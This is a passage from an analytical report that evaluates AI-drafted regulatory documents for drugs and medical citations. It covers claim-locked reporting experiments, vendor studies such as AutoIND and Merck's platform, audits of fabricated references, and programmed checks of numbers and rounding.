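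| Method | Overlap, brain reports | Overlap, trial reports | Reversed results, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 32.3% | 74.7% | 14 |
| Free text with instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 85.9% | 10 |
| Fixed output structure | 22.0% | 90.0% | 13 |
| Labelled evidence passages | 24.1% | 73.2% | 6 |
| Free text, then a checking and rewriting pass | 15.2% | 74.8% | 11 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 17 |
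| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0 |

Claim-locked reporting beat the hybrid template by 37.4 percentage points on the brain reports and by 20.5 on the trial reports. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 60 points, because there were so few brain reports. The second is more precise, but the strongest competitor on the trial reports was a fixed output structure, which reached 90%, 10 points below claim-locked reporting. The trial reports were short and contained few numbers, so there was less to vary.

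A score near 100% is expected, because code prints the numbers from a fixed list. The experiment also shows how much each component matters. With the claim builder alone, and the model still writing out the numbers, overlap on the brain reports was already 85.0%. Adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%. Most of the advantage over the hybrid template therefore came from choosing the claims in advance. The auditor and policy controller added only half a point of overlap, but they cut strongly worded sentences without a qualifier from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

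Despite the extra control, a claim-locked brain report took DeepSeek a median of only 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free text and 295 for the method with a checking pass. The checking pass also produced the least stable reports, because its rewriting introduced new material.

### What the human audits found

Four reviewers read excerpts from the brain reports without knowing which method had produced them. They counted an average of 2.55 overly strong statements per report in free text, 1.85 with the hybrid template and 0.60 with claim-locked reporting. The hybrid template had the most unsupported content, at 2.33 instances per report, compared with 1.65 for free text and 0.53 for claim-locked reporting. It also reversed more trial results than any other method, so tighter control over the format did not always make the content more accurate.

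A second reviewer checked 50 of the trial reports and agreed with the first on 49, so the labels look consistent, but the reviewers were all authors or trained members of the research team. Human annotators had already recorded whether each trial found an increase or a decrease, and the claim-locked system reversed no results because it copied their labels into the report. The other methods had the same evidence and still reversed 6–14% of the results whose direction was clear, which is a worrying rate for such an easy task. In a real CSR, somebody has to establish the direction first, and a mistake at that point would appear in every version of the report.

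Automatic checks of the same reports gave misleading results. One check flagged numbers that had no match in the evidence. It raised 181 flags for claim-locked reporting, 89 for the hybrid template and 213 for free text. When the researchers inspected the flags, they found no invented results for claim-locked reporting, 20 for the hybrid template and 47 for free text. FActScore, a common automatic score for factual support, ranked claim-locked reporting last. It gave full marks to a free-text report that had reversed a result, because the numbers were all in the source, and zero to a claim-locked report that correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

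### Reproducible errors

Identical reports can all be wrong, just as the entries in an intact hash chain can. If the thirteenth patient were left out, claim-locked software would print "12 of 240" every time and score 100% for overlap. Two correct drafts could also have zero overlap if one gave the count and the other the percentage. High overlap shows that the model's random choices no longer affect the numbers, which is useful to a company that has to defend its process.

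The trial experiment also left out inconclusive results. It included only significant increases and decreases, because a result with no direction cannot be reversed. The running example would not have qualified, since the difference between 5.0% and 3.8% could easily be chance. Many safety comparisons in a CSR are similarly inconclusive, and the danger is that the text will present them as reassuring. *Provenance Before Prose* acknowledges that such findings need their own neutral category in the ledger, with a ban on wording that implies a benefit.

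The method also requires preparing claim types, risk tags and lists of names for each field. The system can report only the kinds of claim that somebody anticipated, so it might leave out an unexpected cluster of liver problems if no claim type fits it. The model's connecting prose can still mislead, because a list of banned phrases doesn't catch every paraphrase. The preparation would probably be worthwhile for CSRs, where the tables are standard and the same claims recur from trial to trial. It makes less sense for a Clinical Overview, which is mostly interpretation.

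### AutoIND

Companies report large savings from AI drafting, but they usually publish more about time than about errors. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account. It describes a test of AutoIND, a tool from the software company Weave, on two investigational new drug (IND) applications that the drug company Takeda had already submitted. A company files an IND application to get FDA's permission to start testing a drug in people. For each application, AutoIND drafted summaries of the pharmacology, pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears the drug) and toxicology from dozens of laboratory and animal study reports, which totaled 18,870 pages for one application and 11,425 for the other.

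The first drafts took a measured 3.7 and 2.6 hours with AutoIND. Writing each summary by hand takes about 100 hours, an estimate based on the experience of Takeda's writers that refers to summaries FDA had accepted. The AutoIND times don't include the time a writer would need to bring the drafts to that standard.

One experienced writer scored the drafts on seven qualities and gave them 69.6% and 77.9% of the possible points. Correctness scored above 89% throughout. Emphasis in the toxicology summaries scored lowest, at 7% and 37%, because the drafts described methods at length and gave too little prominence to the findings. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert summaries, yet 35% of the individual study summaries lacked essential details of the study design.

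Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, which seems inconsistent with their own definition. They defined a critical error as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were a wrong NOAEL (the highest dose at which a study observes no harm) and the omission of the mandatory analysis that confirms the strength of the doses the animals received. The expert review found that the tool had assigned NOAELs to test-tube studies, where the concept doesn't apply, and had left out the dose analysis every time. It also found a wrong time of onset (11 hours instead of 7) and an increase where the source had a decrease. The reviewers judged that no single error would necessarily stop a regulator from accepting the document.

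A source link can help a reviewer check a sentence in the draft, but it can't help them notice an analysis that the draft leaves out. To find an omission, someone has to start from the source, or from a list of required content, and look for the matching text. A claim builder with a mandatory field for the dose analysis would have exposed its absence. The test used the October 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may well leave out less.

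An overall quality score can hide a serious mistake. Viswanathan (2026), in *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI*, gives the example of a summary that claims 24 months of stability data for a product when the study ran for 23. Correcting the number changes one character in 117, so a score based on the amount of editing would rate the draft as nearly perfect. The overlap measure for claim-locked reporting would treat 23 and 24 as equal. Viswanathan, who works for the drafting-software company Peer AI, proposes an index that weighs six qualities and gives this draft 82 out of 100. A reader who saw only that score still wouldn't know that the draft overstates the length of the study.

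The AutoIND study has eight authors, four of whom are employees and shareholders of Weave. The Takeda-affiliated authors include Takeda shareholders, and the two companies funded the work. A co-author who works as a consultant and holds no shares in either company did the expert analysis. The authors deserve some credit for publishing so many faults in Weave's product, but a single assessor and two applications from one company are weak evidence for general conclusions.

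### Merck's figures

Merck (2025) reported that its drafting platform cut the average time spent on the first draft of a CSR from 180 hours to 80 and halved the number of errors. The company had already submitted reports written with the platform. McKinsey, the consultancy that developed it with Merck over 18 months, gives the same figures. The software first processes the tables, then uses language models to write 14 required sections of the report, in about five minutes.

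The 80 hours include a full human review, which makes the figure more useful than AutoIND's 3.7 hours. If the software needs five minutes, people account for nearly all of that time. Other vendors' claims are hard to compare with this figure because they use different measures. According to IntuitionLabs, Axtria reports cutting the total time for a CSR by at least 30%, while Clinion reports producing first drafts in two to three days.

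The claim about errors is much harder to assess because Merck did not publish the number of errors before and after, the number of reports, or who counted the errors and how. The categories range from data and citations to terminology and typography, and Merck gave no breakdown. Suppose a typical draft used to have 30 typographical errors and 10 wrong numbers, and now has 10 of each. The total has halved, but the data are no more accurate. The actual improvement may be much better than that, but readers cannot tell from the published figure.

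### An outside test of Merck's tool

AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* describes how an outside company, Resaro, tested Merck's CSR tool, iRAP, in a Singapore pilot on the assurance of AI systems. Resaro planned to compare the generated text with the trial plan and the TFLs that the tool had used. It could not get direct access to these inputs, so it reconstructed them by extracting tables and other content from the generated report. The test used only one report, from one publicly available trial.

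A language model judge (GPT-4o-mini in the example given) then compared each generated paragraph with the reconstructed input, looking for unsupported statements, contradictions and departures from the instructions. Human reviewers checked the paragraphs it flagged.

Because of the reconstruction, the test could not establish that the report matched the trial. If iRAP had taken "11 of 240" from an outdated table and printed it in both the report's table and its text, Resaro would have extracted 11 as the source value, and the judge would have found that the text agreed with it. The test could still catch a paragraph that contradicted a table elsewhere in the report, which is useful, especially if the tool's rule-based code had copied the tables correctly.

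AI Verify Foundation concludes from a human review of flagged paragraphs that the judge was generally reliable. That review can show how many flags were justified, but not how many errors the judge missed, because nobody systematically checked the paragraphs it had passed. The published account also gives no error rate for iRAP, so it doesn't help interpret Merck's claim that errors were halved. The people involved spent about two weeks getting approval to use the data and another two preparing and running the test. For an outside tester, getting access to the source tables seems to be a bigger obstacle than the checking itself.

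### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Published error counts for AI-drafted CSRs remain hard to find. The closest recent evaluation concerns summaries of published studies, which a company might use in a Clinical Overview. In November 2026, Viji Queen, Alisha and colleagues presented *A Sentence-Level Assessment Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated Study Summaries*. They scored 180 sentences that their company's software had generated from 38 papers. The sentences earned an average of 87.4% of the possible points, but 13 (7.2%) contained a critical inaccuracy and 16 (8.9%) had a critical omission. The problems were most common in subgroup analyses, subtle safety findings and the interpretation of outcomes.

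All six authors work for the vendor, MadeAi. They compared the sentences with summaries experts had written for Clinical Overviews, so some "errors" may only reflect an expert's different emphasis, and the comparison would miss any mistake the expert also made. The rates may not carry over to CSRs, where the source is a standard table instead of a journal article. If they did, a 2,000-sentence report would contain about 144 critical inaccuracies, which a reviewer would have to find among more than 1,800 other sentences.

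The study also found that generating the summaries took 95.7% less human effort than writing them, but the saving in total time, including the reviewers' validation, was 47.8%. Merck's drop from 180 hours to 80 is a 56% saving. Both savings are far below AutoIND's 97%, which excludes review time.

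## How generated citations fail

When a language model drafts a Clinical Overview or promotional material, it can cite a paper that doesn't exist. It can also cite a real paper that is unrelated to the claim, or one that supports a slightly different claim. These failures have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss another.

### Seven ways to fail

Suppose a journal has published the invented trial, and a model drafts a slide about the drug's safety. The slide should say that 12 of 240 patients on the drug had a serious adverse event, and cite the paper. The failures below are ordered roughly from those a catalogue search can reveal to those that require a close reading of the paper. The missing citation comes last.

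| Failure | On the slide | What a reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No such publication | Cites an article about the trial that no journal ever published | Search for the title |
| Wrong bibliographic details | Cites the right paper with the wrong year and an identifier that is one digit off | Compare the reference with the catalogue record |
| Real but irrelevant paper | Cites a paper on children's glasses | Read the title |
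| Relevant paper, no support | Cites the paper on the trial's design, which has no results | Look for the result in the paper |
| Support for a weaker or narrower claim | Says the drug "does not increase serious adverse events", when the paper found no statistically significant difference in 478 patients | Compare the wording and the conditions |
| Altered number, direction or population | Says "12 of 238", "fewer than on placebo" or "in patients over 65" | Compare every value |
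| No citation | Says the drug was "well tolerated" and gives no reference | Look for claims that need a source |

One mistake can cause another. An identifier that is one digit off, for example, will probably lead a reviewer to an irrelevant paper. A citation with none of the seven failures can still mislead if the journal has retracted the paper or the model never used it.

### References to papers that do not exist

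A model builds a reference from likely pieces, so most of the pieces are real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of the reference lists in survey papers about language models, found that fabricated references recombine real bibliographic elements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a test of older models in which every fabricated citation paired a real journal with an article title that did not exist. The fabricated citations were also more likely than the real ones to include a link (18% compared with 5%). The names are often familiar too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the names in such references to actual researchers, who had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real citations. A reviewer therefore can't confirm that a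 paper exists by recognising its journal and lead author.

*The Lancet* published the best-known count for medicine in May 2026, an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covers open-access papers in PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describe the method:

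1. The software extracted 125.6 million references from 2.5 million papers. It kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (PMID), the number that the PubMed index gives each of its records.
2. It looked up the record for each identifier and scored how closely its text matched the reference.
3. It passed the mismatches through a series of filters to remove false alarms, such as references with abbreviated titles.
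4. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them listed the title, the reference counted as fabricated. If the paper was real but had the wrong identifier, it counted as a reference error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and by early 2026 to one in 277, about ten times the 2023 share. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, up from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

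Most of the affected papers in the audit (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of 30 references did not exist. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and had plausible dates. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Medical writers often start from a recent review, so they could copy a fabricated reference into a Clinical Overview without using a language model themselves. Publishers are unlikely to have warned them. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

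The audit cannot show who or what invented a reference. Topaz and colleagues name careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible causes. The timing is consistent with AI use, since the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular language models would have reached print.

### What the audit would miss

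Topaz and colleagues estimated their software's precision at 91%. If that applies to the final list, around 360 of the 4,046 references do exist. They did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but had published too little detail about its methods.

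The audit's biggest gap is probably its exclusion of references without a PubMed identifier, which made up 23% of the total (HealthDay, 2026). Fabricated references are especially likely to lack one. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* and found that 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the others. The audit also excluded papers behind a paywall.

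Zhao and colleagues used a broader method and got a much higher figure. They searched for the title of every reference, with or without an identifier, in a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers and in three preprint archives. Some real references never match because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogues, so the researchers took the rate of unmatched references before language models became popular as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. The equivalent figure from the Lancet audit for late 2025 is roughly 0.013% of the references it verified, about a twentieth of that.

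Both figures may differ from the true rate. The excess would include real sources if papers now cite more material that the catalogues don't cover. However, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so a fabricated reference can pass once enough papers have copied it.

Errors in reading the references can also make a check report far more fabricated references than there are. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in its survey papers were fabricated. When the researchers reread 50 of the reference lists from their source files, the rate was about 0.14%. Ready-made tools raise false alarms too. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references, and the one that caught the most problems (32 of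 33) also flagged 36 of the 71 good references.

Peer review doesn't seem to remove many of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the references they judged non-existent were still there.

### Tests of the models themselves

The audits count the citation errors left after authors and editors have had a chance to check, whereas Seifi and Seyfi tested references straight from the models. On 10 March 2026, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and diseases. They switched search off and told the models to use only their training data and not to invent anything. Each model gave ten references per topic, and two experts checked all 300 without knowing which model had produced each one.

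Of these references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist, and 55.0% had at least one error. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Results also varied widely by topic. All ten of Grok-4's references on high pressure inside the skull were correct, but nine of its ten on a type of brain haemorrhage did not exist. A company that tests a tool on one familiar topic could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

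The test was also harsh because it required each model to supply exactly ten references from 2020 or later. A model that had learned only six suitable papers had to break one of its instructions. A writer who asks for "ten recent references" puts the model in the same position.

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the model in conditions closer to everyday use. They turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five people put each question to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026. Web search was available, but the researchers did not record when the model used it. The answers contained 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.13%) were classed as fabricated. Any study missing from PubMed was counted as fabricated, so a few of the 195 may exist.

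Search may well have contributed to the difference between 28.3% and 7.13%, but the two tests also used different models, topics and instructions, and nobody knows how often ChatGPT-5 searched. Bernstein and colleagues warn against reading their result as progress over an older model, GPT-4o mini, which had a fabrication rate of 7.9% in an earlier study.

### Wrong bibliographic details

Errors in the details were far more common than invented papers. Only 49.34% of the orthopaedic references had all seven details right, and only 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had no faulty reference. The PubMed identifier was wrong in 37.28% of references, the title in 30.70% and the year in 7.24%. Only one medical student graded each answer, so some of the recorded errors may be grading mistakes.

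The errors suggest that the model often rebuilt references from fragments. It merged the titles of similar studies and attributed papers to researchers who had written related ones. If the journal was wrong, the volume and page numbers were often wrong too. The model seemed to cite well-known studies with distinctive titles more accurately, presumably because they appeared more often in its training data and resembled fewer other papers.

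A wrong page number wastes a minute of a reviewer's time. A blended title is worse, because she cannot tell whether the model misnamed a real paper or invented one. She may discard a good source if her search finds nothing, or attach the claim to the wrong study if she corrects the reference to match a similar paper.

Wrong identifiers cause more trouble in software than in print. A drafting tool that stores only the identifier will fetch whatever paper has that number and show its title, authors and journal, with no typing errors to reveal the mistake.

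### Real papers on the wrong subject

In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) measured how often language models cite real papers that are irrelevant to the claim. Two small Gemini models, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, had to decide whether the literature supported each of 100 expert-written biomedical claims and, if they could, give PubMed identifiers for relevant papers. Without search, they gave 335 identifiers, of which 327 existed. A model from another company judged only 3 of those 327 papers relevant to the claim. For a claim about headache and cognitive impairment, one model cited "Improving access to appointments at Laurie Pike Health Centre".

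The high share of identifiers that exist is weak evidence that the citations are correct. PubMed numbers its records roughly in the order it adds them, so most numbers in its range belong to some paper. A model that only imitates the look of these numbers will usually produce one that matches a real record. Checking only that each identifier exists would have passed 98% of these citations, and nearly all of those were useless.

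Search made a large difference. When the models could write their own PubMed queries and read the abstracts, about two thirds of the papers they cited were relevant (269 of 399), and they almost never cited a paper they had not retrieved. The other third were off topic, even though the models had the abstracts. The judge assessed only whether a paper studied the things in the claim and the relationship between them, so the share that supported the model's verdict may have been lower.

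The type of search mattered too. Saglain also used the claim itself as the query, much as some drafting software does when it looks for a source after writing the sentence. Among claims that experts had linked to papers, this search found one of those papers for only 6%, compared with 19–20% when the models wrote their own short queries. Finding the right paper was the main difficulty in this test. The models gave the right verdict on 62% of claims with their own searches and on 79–86% when they were given the experts' papers directly.

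This was a pilot study with few claims and two small models from one developer. A larger model might reproduce more identifiers correctly. But the difference between 3 in 327 and two in three is too big to be chance, and a company has little reason to let any model cite identifiers from memory.

### Relevant papers that do not support the claim

When models search, invented references become rare and unsupported citations become the main problem. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave AI agents thousands of unsolved biomedical questions and ten tools for searching databases of papers, trials and drugs. He then audited 4,863 citations from three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and found that only about 0.7% did not exist.

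A language model compared the claim with the cited paper's title and abstract for the 4,649 citations that could be checked against a real record. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. Some citations in the last group were to unrelated papers. One agent named the correct trial and gave roughly the right effectiveness for a COVID-19 vaccine, about 91%, but the identifier it gave belonged to an ophthalmology study. Such an error is hard to notice because the sentence itself is true.

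The 15.9% rate depends on the judge, GLM-5.1, which was also one of the three models audited. It does not seem to have favoured its own citations, since it rated them worst. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the overall rate at 10.6%. Reading only abstracts could have produced false alarms, because a safety result may appear only in the body of a paper, but a recheck of 149 citations against the full text gave a rate of 16.1%. Non-expert human checkers flagged fewer citations and often disagreed with the model judges, and no medical experts have checked the results yet. SourceCheckup, another system for testing medical citations, also uses language models as judges.

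Reviewers who check one citation per paragraph could easily miss these errors, because 73% of the otherwise well-sourced answers with an unsupported citation also had one that supported its claim. The citations were worse in the reference answers that a language model wrote for the benchmark. Nearly all their identifiers existed, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claim, so Jeong did not use those citations for marking.

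Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar pattern in reports on general topics. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the cited sentence. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. The proportion of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

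These factual scores may be too low. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the fact check also used the shortened text, but in their outline of the software, both checks receive the same page content. If both used the shortened text, a correct figure from further down the page would have failed, because the judge rejected any fact it could not find. The first 800 words of a published account of the running example's trial might end in the methods, well before the table of serious adverse events.

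Two other rules could have lowered the scores. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to support. It also tested each cited page separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two pages could fail both tests. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, but this would not necessarily have corrected for the rules. The ranking of the models is probably more informative than the percentages.

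### More searching, less support

In the same study, factual support fell as the models searched more. The researchers let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, per report:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

That is an average fall of 42 percentage points, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. A fixed cut at 5,000 characters applies at every search depth, so it would not produce this decline by itself, but it could contribute if longer searches led the models to longer documents. The rule about uncited sentences could also contribute if longer searches produced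 longer passages. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the two models declined at very different rates.

Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with a tool that advertises how many sources it has consulted. Saglain's models did fairly well when given one claim and the right abstracts. Combining dozens of pages into a report is harder, and somebody may need to check each claim against its source afterwards.

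### Weaker claims and altered details

A source that supports only part of a claim can appear to support all of it. The published paper on the running example's trial might include the conclusion that there was no statistically significant difference in serious adverse events. A model summarising that paper could easily write that the drug does not increase them. But the trial's confidence interval includes an increase of up to 4.9 percentage points on the drug, so the paper supports only the weaker statement. A claim can also cover more than its evidence does. For example, if it omits the limit of 30 days after the last dose, it appears to cover long-term safety.

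Models probably make this mistake partly because abstracts tend to leave out conditions that appear in the methods, and a summary of an abstract leaves out more. It probably also happens when the writer supplies a strong statement and asks for a reference, because the model will return the nearest paper it can find, which may support only part of the statement.

The "partly supports" group in *OpenBioRQ* gives some idea of how common this is. One judge put 46.7% of citations in it and the other put 28.1%, so its boundary is vague. When Jeong had 25 of these citations judged again with only "yes" or "no" as options, 10 became "no", including papers that were tangential, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. On that basis he estimates that up to about a quarter of the real citations might fail a strict test. The sample is tiny, but a strict test is closer to what a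 reviewer of promotional material applies.

A wrong number, direction of effect or population is a clearer error because the source contradicts the sentence. A model can introduce one by misreading a table's column headings, combining two trials or applying a subgroup's result to everyone. The reversed results in the test of claim-locked reporting showed that direction is a particular risk. A check for topic or similar wording can miss these errors because the sentence and its source share nearly all their words.

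### Missing citations

Most of the percentages above cover only the citations that models gave, so they leave out uncited claims. A model could raise its score for support by citing only its safest statements. Onweller and colleagues found that models that gave more citations tended to be less factually accurate, and they suggest that selective citing may work better. That would help a reader only if the model also left the uncited claims out of the text.

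Citations can be missing because a model answered from memory and retrieved nothing to cite. On one set of especially hard questions in *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 gave more than 60% of their answers without using any tools. In *Cited but Not Verified*, three open-weight models produced valid citations for 17–40% of the questions, compared with 83–100% for the commercial models.

Citations can also be missing because of how a claim is worded. A sentence containing "12 of 240" obviously needs a source, but "the safety profile was as expected" reads like a remark, so a model or a writer may leave it uncited. It is still a claim about earlier evidence, and a regulator could ask what that evidence was.

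### How often people misquote their sources

People make most of these errors too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical publications with the sources they cited. Of about 32,000 statements, an estimated 16.9% misrepresented their source (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%). About half of these errors, or 8.0% of all statements, were major, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. In one minor error, an article reported "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The same error in the running example would be reporting fifteen patients when twelve patients had fifteen events.

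An earlier review by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4% and the rate of major errors at 11.9%. The 2025 figures are lower because they correct for studies that counted references instead of statements. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, so counting references made the error rate look higher. With the same correction, the studies in the 2015 review give a total of 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* gives a separate estimate of 14.5%.

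At the human rates, a Clinical Overview with 100 citations to the literature would contain about 17 errors, 8 of them major. At the rates in *OpenBioRQ*, it would contain 11 to 16 unsupported citations, not counting any that support only part of the claim. The models look worse than people, but perhaps not by much on the most serious errors. The comparison is rough because the human figures come mostly from published articles, which authors and journals had a chance to correct, while the models' answers were unedited and dealt with unsettled questions. No study in the 2025 review counted missing citations, so there is no human baseline for those.

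The human error rate is also a poor target for regulated documents. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of advertisements. Reviewers of promotional claims compare each statement with its source, which journals rarely do, so they would still find many errors in a draft that was only as accurate as the average medical article.

None of these tests included GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Jeong ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on his hardest questions, but scored only their answers and did not audit their citations. The newest models may well invent fewer references, especially with search on. It is harder to guess whether their sources support their claims more often, because newer versions did not always do better in *Cited but Not Verified*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% for factual support, against 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, against 59% for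 GPT-5.2.

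## Checks done by ordinary programs

Ordinary code can find an invented reference or a miscalculated percentage without a language model. It applies fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same result, and a reviewer who doubts the result can rerun the check. Programmed checks suit questions that a lookup or calculation can answer, but someone has to write each rule and may get it wrong.

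### Looking up references

Suppose a slide cites the published paper on the running example's trial and gives its DOI, a permanent identifier for an online publication. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a procedure for lecturers who mark computing dissertations. The procedure first flags the reference if its identifier leads nowhere or if no index, such as Crossref or PubMed, lists its title. If the reference passes, the procedure then compares its authors, year, journal, volume and pages with the index's record. This comparison will reveal the mismatch if the DOI on the slide is one digit off and belongs to another paper.

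A program that accepts only identical text would reject some correct references. A journal may publish a paper online in December 2025 and in print in February 2026, and one index may list "J. Smith" where another lists "Jane Smith". *CiteAudit* (2026), a system for checking references, therefore matches the titles of academic papers strictly but accepts variations in authors' names and reasonable differences in year and venue.

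If the index record for the paper has no page numbers, a program can't use it to check the pages on the slide. The program will flag good references if it treats the gap as a mismatch, but it may pass a bad one if it ignores the gap. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) sorts each field into agreement, contradiction or missing evidence. Code settles the clear cases, and a language model handles the rest. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the system caught 378 of 467 bad citations and wrongly flagged 54 of 2,889 good ones, so about one flag in eight was a false alarm. When the model judged the same retrieved records in a single step, the F1 score fell by 19.8 points, so comparing the fields separately seems to make the system much more accurate.

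Ready-made tools raise more false alarms than that. Badalova and Mayr tested five, and the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 of 71 good references and missed 15 of the 33 problematic ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute such errors partly to software misreading references in PDF files and partly to gaps in the databases. A drug company can avoid the misreading if its drafting software stores each reference as structured data from the start.

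### Recomputing percentages and totals

For the claim about patients on the drug, a program divides 12 by 240, multiplies by 100 and gets 5.0%, which matches the text. Even this simple check needs a rounding rule. If three of the 240 patients had pneumonia, the percentage would be exactly 1.25%, halfway between 1.2% and 1.3%. Jen, Varney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Key Considerations When Understanding Differences in Statistical Methodology Implementations Across Programming Languages* that the standard rounding function in SAS, the commercial software that drug companies have traditionally used, rounds such ties away from zero, while the one in R, a free alternative, rounds them to the nearest even digit. SAS therefore gives 1.3% and R gives 1.2%, and both work as documented. In a group of 240, the two rules give different percentages for one in every twelve possible patient counts.

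Some ties are also hard for a computer to recognise. *Rounding in SAS*, a guide to these functions, gives the example of 2048.1375 minus 2048. The answer should be 0.1375, which rounds to 0.138 to three decimal places, but the computer stores a number just below the tie, so it may round down to 0.137.

A company can specify one rounding rule in its analysis plan and program the check to match. Another approach is to accept any printed value within half a unit of its last digit. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, use this rule in a study of papers written by AI agents. If the data give the value $u$ and the text prints $v$ with $d$ decimal places, the two match when

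$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d} \times (1 + 10^{-9})$$

The last factor allows for tiny storage errors. For the pneumonia cases, $u$ is 1.25 and $d$ is 1, so the rule accepts both 1.2 and 1.3.

How a program checks a total depends on whether a patient can be counted in more than one row. If 7 of the 12 patients with serious events are men and 5 are women, the program can check that the two counts add up to 12. It can't do the same for types of event, because a patient with both pneumonia and a fracture appears in two rows. It should instead check that no single type has more patients than the total.

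A program can sometimes reject a number without seeing its source. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for spotting anomalies in psychology papers, describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 25 people answer on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, their mean can be 6.96 or 7.00 but not 6.98. Percentages have similar gaps. Among 240 patients, 12 events make 5.0% and 13 make 5.4%, so "5.2%" must be wrong even if the text gives no count. A related program, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a check of roughly 250,000 p-values with statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers examined. Such tests are useful to an outside reviewer who can't get the sponsor's tables.

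These checks can also pass a wrong sentence. The table below shows the results of two checks on possible versions of the first claim. The second check compares the count, denominator and percentage with the row and column named in the claim ledger.

| Text about patients on the drug | Is the percentage right for the count? | Does the text match the table cell? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 240 (5.0%) | Yes | Yes |
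| 12 of 240 (5.2%) | No, it should be 5.0% | No |
| 12 of 238 (5.0%) | Yes, 5.04% rounds to 5.0% | No, the denominator is 240 |
| 15 of 240 (6.3%) | Yes, if ties round up | No, this counts events, not patients |
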